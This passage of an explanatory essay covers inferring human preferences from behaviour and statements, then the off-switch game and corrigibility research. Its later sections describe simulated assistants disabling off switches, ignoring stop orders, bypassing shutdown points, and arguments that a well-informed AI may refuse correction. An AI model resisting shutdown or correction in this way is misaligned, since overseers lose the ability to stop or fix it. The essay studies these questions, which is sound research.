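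The researchers therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person moved around a grid, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as she did. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that she planned the same way on similar tasks. They also needed one of two further assumptions. In one version, the assistant was given her rewards on 7,000 practice grids and had to infer them on 1,000 others. In the other, it was given none of her rewards but started from a planner trained to be rational, and adjusted it to fit her behaviour.

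This table shows how much of the possible reward the assistant could collect on average, using the rewards it inferred, across 12 kinds of simulated people:

| Assumption about the person | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with practice rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
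| Learned planner, with neither of these | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the researchers removed the starting assumption that the person was nearly rational, the network could still imitate her, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For naive people whose choices had no random noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality collected 96.1% of the reward, while the learned planner with known practice rewards collected 91.1%. The exact planner did well because those people still tended to end up at the best spot on the grid, which was all the assistant needed to know. When their choices were noisy, the exact planner collected only 47.7%, while the learned planner collected 98.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that assistants need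 a mixture of known human biases and flexible learning, at least until neural networks get better at planning.

To apply the version with known rewards to Alice's lunches, someone would have to label practice meals with her real preferences, and those labels would depend on someone's judgement about when she chose well.

### When a weakness reveals more

If the assistant models a bias correctly, it can learn more than it would from perfect behaviour. A rational Alice who preferred the salad would order it and eat it, which shows only that S is greater than D. A naive Alice orders the salad and then takes the doughnut, which also shows how strong her preference is, because S must be between 1.25 and 2 times D.

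Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect in simulations. They gave simulated people various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the assistant an exact model of how each person chose. In small random environments, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their rewards than rational behaviour did.

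They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the assistant learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching them gave the assistant about one bit of information, enough to narrow four equally likely possibilities down to two.

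Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would be another form of the teaching in the paperclip game, but it would be a poor idea while driving on a real road.

The benefit depends on the assistant having the right model of the person. When it assumed noisy rationality, its inferences about biased people could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting belief. A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an assistant that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. All the people in these tests were simulated.

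### How much a wrong human model matters

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred θ. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the assistant expects and still lead it to infer a badly wrong θ. But the proof relies on her behaviour differing from the model at precisely the actions the assistant happens to observe, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

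They also proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their preferences. Roughly, if Alice already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her must not make her switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities of her choices are from the true ones. The constant c measures how sharply those probabilities depend on θ. If c is very small, the guarantee is weak, because even a small error in the human model could leave a large error in θ.

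The researchers then collected recordings of 10 people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. An assistant that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where they were trying to land, but its estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of human piloting more realistic.

This result is compatible with the poor performance that Chan and colleagues found, because treating a strongly biased person as noisily rational is not a small error. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one θ fits the person's behaviour best, so their guarantee doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The guarantee limits only the error in θ, and in some situations even a small error could cause a lot of harm.

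More recent work finds a similar divide between mild and serious errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that if a person is slightly mistaken about her goal, the error in the reward the assistant learns is limited. If the assistant misjudges how noisy her choices are, it only rescales the reward. For example, if it assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3, it will eventually think that all her preferences are three times as strong as they are, but it will rank them correctly. The scale still matters when the assistant compares her preferences with something else, such as the bother of answering a question. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on people's mistakes, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, which isn't true of someone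 still learning what she likes.

Even a perfect human model may not be enough to determine what an assistant should do. Suppose the assistant knows that Alice discounts hyperbolically and is noisily rational with β = 1, and it watches her at the counter for years. She takes the doughnut about 88% of the time, because at that moment it is worth 8 to her and the salad is worth 6. But she would take it just as often if the doughnut were worth 3 and the salad 2, since discounting would reduce the salad's value to 1 at the counter and the difference would still be 2. An assistant that doesn't discount should serve the salad in the first case and the doughnut in the second.

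Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment of limited length. The person's behaviour does not determine which policy would be best for someone who discounts differently over the first step, whether she is naive, self-aware or good at sticking to her plans.

Their theorem covers one environment at a time, so observing Alice in a different situation can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments if the assistant has seen behaviour in sufficiently different ones. If Alice is naive, her advance orders would show which values are correct, because she would usually order the salad if they were 12 and 8, and the doughnut if they were 2 and 3. If she is self-aware and can change her order for free, the assistant would learn more from seeing whether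 she goes out of her way to avoid the counter.

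## When what people say and what they choose disagree

An assistant that can't tell from Alice's lunches what she values could go by what she says instead, but people often leave out things that matter to them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wants to avoid but didn't mention. If he had always paid extra to avoid long layovers, his past bookings would have been a better guide than his instructions.

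### Written instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent learns more about a person's attitude to risk from written instructions or from past choices. In early 2026, 267 people in the United States completed four tasks:

1. They chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing.
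3. They decided whether an agent should receive their instructions or the record of their choices.
4. They made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

The researchers set up two agents for each person, both using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the person's first 13 choices and the other the person's written instructions. Either the person or an agent picked the lottery that determined the person's bonus, so everyone had a reason to write useful instructions.

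The agent that saw past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for the agent that saw instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the person. The 3-point gap between choices and instructions is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions, provided neither was between lotteries where one was plainly better.

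The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. An agent scored 73% using instructions that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices, so words can convey nearly everything the choices do. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as people's, but length and care don't fully explain the difference, because instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's when GPT-5.4 also acted as the agent.

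Some preferences are especially hard to describe. Someone might take a sure $10 over an 80% chance of $14, but prefer a 20% chance of $14 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of rational choice, her preference shouldn't change. The researchers checked for up to four such inconsistencies. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

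Past choices were the more accurate source for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate source for their agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

The scoring favours past choices, because an agent succeeds by predicting what the person will choose. Suppose someone writes "never gamble when there is a safe option" and then gambles on one of the new questions. An agent that follows the instruction gets that question wrong, even if the person regrets the gamble. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people's instructions or their past choices are closer to what they endorse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when short-sightedness or a wish to look good makes a person's words and choices disagree, it may be unclear what the person's true preferences are.

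The new questions were also of the same kinds as the old ones. Two were old questions with the prizes multiplied by ten, five were slight variations, and six tested for the same inconsistencies with different probabilities. An assistant that had seen only Alice's lunches would have much less evidence about which flight to book her, whereas she could rule out long layovers in one sentence.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

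Social media companies rely on revealed preferences when they rank posts by *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking, replying and watching. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether users wanted what this ranking gave them. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

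This table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the newest tweets varied among themselves.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
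| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first. Their behaviour therefore favoured the algorithm, while their ratings favoured it only slightly overall and went against it for politics. What people said and what they did conflicted mostly over political tweets, especially angry ones.

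Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 collected. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship, and more happiness. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side became less common, while tweets hostile to the other side did not. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

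In one sense, ranking by stated preferences gave people exactly what they asked for. Seeing less of the other side may still be bad for society, but that is an objection to the preferences themselves and would apply however the feed had learned them. When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell and readers did not see more from their own side.

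The pool of tweets may also have affected the result, because the algorithm had picked about half of them and polite posts from the other side may have been rare. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds and still included a similar amount of content from across the political divide. The posts they put at the top overlapped less with an engagement-based ranking than a random selection did.

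### A user with two selves

People spend more time on a feed that shows these posts, but they may not want them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips without thinking, and the host refills it, believing that the guest loves them. The guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

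Kleinberg and colleagues model one user as two selves. The reflective self, which they call system 2, gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The impulsive self, or system 1, reacts only to the post on the screen. With probability p, it moves on to the next post, whatever the reflective self wants. They call p the *moreishness* of the content.

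A visit then has two parts. The reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps scrolling for an average of p/(1 − p) more posts, and each of these wastes W. This gives

average visit length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects the benefit to be negative.

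Suppose v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its posts more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Visits get longer but benefit the user less. At p = 0.8, a visit would last nine posts and leave her worse off by 1, so she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

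The platform could instead make its posts more interesting. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, visits also last eight posts, but each visit is worth 4.8 to the user. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell this improvement from the change that left her with nothing.

More engagement can also be good for a user, up to a point. Suppose that the more moreish a post is, the more valuable it is, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. As visits get longer, the benefit rises from 3 to a peak of 4 at six posts, then falls to zero at about eleven and a half. So whether a platform should aim for longer visits depends on the kind of content it has and how long visits already are.

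In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and it harms them because its model of them is wrong. Most real platforms have a further problem, because they earn money from advertising and benefit when people stay longer.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is like the earlier assumption that Alice's craving for a doughnut is a weakness. Their assumption seems reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who thinks she ought to read more news and is happy watching videos of dogs. The model can describe both people, but a platform can't use it to determine which of them is using the app.

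### When a choice isn't a vote

Engagement can mislead a platform even when nobody gives in to an impulse. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in posts with the values that 715 American users of X said they held. Posts from accounts they followed generally matched their values, while the algorithm tended to promote posts that didn't, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*.

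People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies often didn't, because they replied to argue. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, replies made up just 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on what the algorithm showed next. Someone who replies to object to a post may therefore see more posts like it.

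A person who argues with a post may be acting entirely on her considered values, and a platform is mistaken if it reads her reply as a request for more posts like it. The platform could fix this by treating likes and replies as different kinds of evidence, without deciding which of her selves is the real one.

Field experiments have begun to test other rankings on social media users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned each person a feed ranked by engagement, a feed with the newest posts first, or a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Compared with the newest-first feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37%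 before the election and nearly 80% after it.

After the election, people with the less toxic feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. But engagement ranking had not significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared. A company that looked only at those actions would probably have missed the difference in enjoyment. Bluesky's users lean left, though, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

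A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative rankings over six months with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford describes one that added news from ideologically diverse sources and another that promoted posts with support from both parties. The designers based these rankings on their own view of what is good for public debate, as did the designers of the less toxic feed on Bluesky. Testing such rankings can show whether there are better targets than engagement, but not whether a platform should rely on what each user says she wants.

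### Reasons to distrust what people say

Economists have usually trusted choices more than statements. Milli and colleagues mention two reasons: statements may not predict what people do, and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. For example, a person can easily say they want to read about foreign policy, perhaps to impress someone, without being willing to spend an hour reading about it.

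The answer can also depend on how general the question is. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a survey in which 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. But participants in the Twitter audit, who rated actual tweets without knowing which feed they came from, slightly preferred the algorithm's. This suggests that someone's opinion of algorithms in general poorly predicts how they will rate the posts, though the two groups were different, so it doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves.

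YouGov also found that the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. They may know better than anyone what these feeds are like. They may also be defending a habit, or the feed may have changed their views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X's feed changed users' political opinions. Neither survey answers nor hours spent scrolling are enough to distinguish these explanations.

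### Three ways to combine the evidence

Platforms already use both what users say and what they choose. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and include the predictions in their rankings. But users answer few of these questions, so engagement still has much more influence.

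An assistant can combine words and choices by treating both as noisy evidence of the same θ. Suppose Alice's assistant starts with a 50% belief that she puts health first. She tells it that she wants to eat healthily. The assistant expects 80% of people who put health first to say this, and 40% of people who put taste first, because it sounds good. Her statement therefore doubles the odds that she puts health first. If she then orders one burger, the noisily rational model with β = 1 and a one-point difference lowers the probability to about 42%.

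After Alice orders ten burgers, the odds that she puts health first are about 1 in 11,000. People make many more choices than statements, so under this model the choices almost always outweigh the statements. But ten burger orders may have a single cause, like the salad orders that followed one bad curry. If the assistant assumes that 20% of people, whatever they value, order burgers every time out of habit, the probability that Alice puts health first is 63% after the same ten orders. This is because the orders are mostly evidence that she has the habit.

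Allowing for shared causes makes this approach much better, but it still assumes there is one θ to find. If Alice wants the burger and also wishes she didn't, her order and her request are both accurate, but they are about different things. An assistant that averaged them might serve a small burger with a salad, which would satisfy neither the craving nor the diet.

Another approach is to let one source override the other. Following choices over statements assumes that people choose well and that the assistant knows what each choice means, so it fails for the guest with the potato chips and the user who argues with strangers. Following statements instead assumes that the person thought about what she said, put it precisely enough to follow and still means it, so it fails for the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight.

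Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the instructions and the past choices. On questions where the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects how the companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation.

Neither past choices nor instructions were right every time. With Claude, the two agents disagreed on 25% of questions, and because each question offered only two lotteries, exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. The agent using past choices was three percentage points more accurate overall, so it was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent using instructions was right in about 11. Always following past choices would therefore give the wrong answer in about 44% of disagreements.

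A milder version of this approach uses statements to define the target and treats behaviour only as evidence about it. In the preprint of the Twitter audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a method that counts passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want to see. They also describe a system that uses when people return to the platform to judge whether its recommendations fit their deeper preferences. This makes sense in the model with two selves, where the reflective self decides whether to open the app, although real people also open apps on impulse. Even in the model, return visits reveal little about how much she gains, because she opens the app for a benefit of 2 just as she does for a benefit of 3.

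Letting statements override choices looks most reasonable when the person foresaw the conflict, as Alice did, but it doesn't settle her case. She asked in advance for junk food to be refused, then said "ignore that and order me a burger." Both are statements, so the assistant would need another rule for deciding which one counts.

It could instead ask her about the conflict: "You wanted me to refuse burgers. Is tonight an exception, or have you dropped the diet?" This assumes she knows the answer, will give it honestly and doesn't mind the interruption. Asking is usually the best of the three approaches for a dinner assistant, because one question takes a few seconds and can tell apart explanations that another month of orders might not.

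Some evidence suggests that talking to people about their preferences helps. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. A feed that people specified through a structured manual process did not do significantly better than the baseline. These results still rely on people saying which feed they liked, so they share the weaknesses of other stated preferences.

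Companies are also making it easier for users to say what they want to see. In *How to train your algorithm*, Leech (2026) describes an Instagram feature that shows people the topics their feed favours and lets them edit the list, and a test on Threads that let users post a request to the algorithm. The changes on Threads were temporary, which suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television finale but not someone who wants to stop reading angry posts for good. Both features also rely on users to notice that something is wrong. A platform could instead compare what users say with what they do and ask them about any conflict, perhaps once a month, since asking about every post would annoy them.

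Alice's answer may also depend on when the assistant asks. At ten at night, when she is hungry, she may say that the diet is over, but the next morning she may say that she meant to keep it, partly because she would like that to be true. Asking at both times would show whether her answer changes with her appetite. If she confirms the diet every morning and still orders a burger every night, the assistant would know that she hadn't forgotten her request or worded it badly, but it would still have to decide what to do about the next order.

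## When an assistant should accept correction from a person who may be mistaken

If the assistant refuses Alice's next burger order, it does so because it thinks she is making a mistake. She may think the assistant is mistaken and tell it to stop interfering. In an assistance game they share a payoff, so they can't disagree about whose interests count, but they can disagree about what serves those interests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this disagreement to a single decision.

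### Act, stop or ask

The assistant is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

1. Act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. She gets U.
2. Switch itself off. She gets 0.
3. Tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

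The third option is to defer to the person. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring gives her the larger of U and 0. Acting at once gives her U, and switching off gives her 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

This argument holds only if her decision depends on U and the assistant is uncertain about U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the off switch whether the action was good or bad, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and stopping, which can't beat the better of the two. If the assistant already knows U, deferring to a rational person leads to the same choice it would have made itself, and deferring to someone who sometimes makes mistakes is worse.

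### How often she can be wrong

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4). Deferring to a perfectly rational person is worth 6, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, deferring is worth

6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only if p is below 0.4. If the assistant is 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10p, so deferring is better only if p is below 0.05.

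| Confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring, if she errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an assistant that expects the action to be good should defer to a person who is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. If the person errs 10% of the time, the assistant should no longer defer once it is more than 90% confident that the action is good.

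A person may not benefit from telling the assistant to stop. If the assistant is 95% confident that it should act, and someone who errs 10% of the time tells it to stop, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to about 68%. Going ahead is still worth about 3.6 on average, so it does.

An assistant should also defer more readily when more is at stake. If a bad action would lose 1,000 points instead of 10, even an assistant that was 99.5% confident should defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time.

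*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person to have different error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a stopped one 0, and the assistant is 95% confident that its action is good. Acting without asking is then worth 9. Deferring is worth 8.55 if the person stops every bad action but also 10% of good ones, and 9.05 if the person allows every good action but stops only 10% of bad ones. By this calculation, a confident assistant has more reason to consult someone who approves nearly everything than someone careful who sometimes stops it needlessly.

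Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the case where the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Deferring beats the better of acting and stopping by

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when her decisions follow U closely and when the assistant is more uncertain.

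### Deference that fades as the assistant learns

An assistant in an assistance game is supposed to learn, and as it learns, σ shrinks and the first term in the formula approaches zero. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the second term doesn't approach zero, so eventually the assistant does better by not deferring.

Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. An assistant is fully updated when it has learned everything it can about what people want. It then learns nothing new from an order to stop, so uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey.

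The problem can arise long before that, because an assistant that expects to learn more later can plan for it now. Suppose it is 60% confident that the action is good and the person errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. Suppose it could also learn U for certain in another way, such as by reading her records. It would then propose only good actions, but she would wrongly stop a tenth of them, so this plan would be worth 5.4. If it disabled the off switch first, the plan would be worth 6. The assistant therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still quite unsure whether the action is good. In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the only source of information about U, but they note that other sources could give the assistant an incentive to disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

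Some uncertainty may remain after this learning, as in the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where the best first move for one shape was also a best move for the other. But the assistant has a reason to defer only if the person's decision could resolve the uncertainty. The critics argue that if nothing can resolve it, the assistant will act on an average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed goal.

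Developers could try to keep the assistant more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the assistant was more willing to wait but less useful. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from, because an assistant that is too uncertain about what the person wants can't pick a good action to propose.

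### Whether a well-informed assistant should obey

If the assistant really is right 99% of the time and the person 90% of the time, the person is better off when the assistant decides. Rohin Shah has replied to the objection in a similar way, arguing that an assistant with an accurate model of someone would refuse to be switched off only when refusing was good for that person. He sees nothing wrong with that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer her an off switch.

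Shah also answers the worry that the assistant ends up with a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because a designer who writes one down will leave something out. An assistant that has gathered evidence for a long time should omit less, and when the stakes are high enough, it has good reason to spend a very long time learning before it does anything drastic. But he concedes that nobody knows how to specify the possible preferences and the model of the human exactly, and that even small errors in them might be dangerous.

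This concession matters because the assistant must judge from its own beliefs whether it is well informed. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might listen carefully to what people said about colours, but if it had ruled out every goal without paperclips, nothing they said could convince it that they didn't want any.

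### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can stop an off switch from working. In its example game, an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a parameter θ. The person knows θ and can tell the assistant what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the assistant values the risky action at 2 or 54.

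The faulty assistant prefers the risky action whatever θ is. An order to stop gives it information about θ, but that information can't change its decision, so it will ignore the order if it can. It loses 50 points in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the person would be better off not playing, whatever orders she gives.

She does much better if the programmers make the assistant shut down on command, regardless of its beliefs. She tells it to take the safe action, and to shut down if it starts on the risky one. A working assistant earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

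The earlier proof that deferring is never worse doesn't apply to this game because it assumes that the assistant's belief about U is correct. Carey argues that this kind of deference would be reliable only if the assistant were uncertain about everything that could matter. Calculating with that much uncertainty would be impractical, and any shortcut could introduce errors of its own.

Less dramatic errors can also make an assistant disobey when it shouldn't. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives an order in every round and an assistant that can follow it or do something else. They proved that if its model is correct, an assistant that acts on its average estimate of θ does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes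 she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although it takes longer to learn from her.

This advantage can disappear if the assistant doesn't know about something Alice cares about. Suppose it knows about taste and health but not price, and she orders a cheap soup that is less tasty and less healthy than the stew. If the assistant assumes that she wants more of both, it can only explain her order as a mistake, so it sends the stew. In the simulations, assistants that were missing relevant features such as price obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

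They also propose a way to detect features missing from the assistant's model. The assistant picks the θ that makes her orders so far most probable, so after seeing only one order, it will agree with that order if any θ could make it the best choice. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have agreed with each if it had seen only that one. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped assistants with missing features and did not harm the others after the first ten orders. Carey objects that an assistant protected against some errors in its model will still resist correction when the model has other errors.

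### A person who can't rank her options

An assistant can also stop deferring to a person because it overestimates how often she makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this can happen even if she makes none. Her preferences are *incomplete* if she can't rank some options and doesn't consider them equally good either.

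Suppose Alice judges food by health and by pleasure and has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. A salad scores 3 for health and 1 for pleasure, and a pizza scores 1 for health and 3 for pleasure. If she has to choose, she picks the salad on days when she gives health more than half the weight, and the pizza on other days. An assistant that assumes she has a single scale will treat many of these choices as slips. It will therefore overestimate p, and a high p is a reason not to defer.

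Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say that they can't rank two options. The assistant then learns a separate score for each thing they care about, and in one version an option counts as better only if it scores better without a trade-off. They prove that with this change, deferring to a rational person is never clearly worse than acting or stopping. They also criticise the usual way of collecting data for RLHF, which makes people choose between two answers even when they can't compare them.

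This is a good reason to collect the data differently, but a weaker reason to defer than it may seem. If no option is clearly worse, the assistant doesn't have to defer. If the person makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of what she wants, deferring is still worse than making its own best choice.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to her, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. An assistant may also stop asking because answering takes the person effort. When it is 95% confident, deferring to someone who never errs is worth only 0.5 more than acting, so it would stop asking if each question bothered her by 0.6. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalise an assistant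 for asking.

### Obeying as a separate rule

Many researchers want a stronger kind of deference. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Creators can be wrong about whether an intervention is corrective, so an assistant that obeys only when it thinks they are probably right does not meet this definition. To meet it, developers could add a separate rule that the assistant must obey an order to stop, whatever it believes about θ.

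A rule requiring the assistant to defer can be worth having even if it sometimes makes the assistant obey a mistaken order. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that its action is good, and the person errs 10% of the time. If that confidence is justified, deferring loses 0.5 points. If it is misplaced and such actions are good only 60% of the time, deferring gains 3 points. A designer who sees more than a one in seven chance that the confidence is misplaced should therefore impose the rule. The assistant can't be trusted to work this out itself, because it would rely on the same belief that may be wrong. Carey argues for rules that rest on weaker assumptions. A built-in shutdown command needs one small, carefully checked piece of software to work, whereas deference based on uncertainty needs the assistant's whole starting belief and reward function to be right.

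But an assistant that has to obey an order to stop may try to avoid receiving one. When Carey added a way round the point at which the person could shut the assistant down, the faulty assistant took it. Two simple repairs also failed:

- With a large reward for shutting down, the assistant shut down even when it was working properly, so it was useless.
- With a reward equal to what it expected to earn by carrying on, it had no strong preference either way. But a tiny benefit from avoiding the off switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, was enough to make it do so.

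Soares and colleagues therefore ask that the assistant not only obey the order but also have no incentive to prevent or cause it. Any AI systems it builds should obey such orders too.

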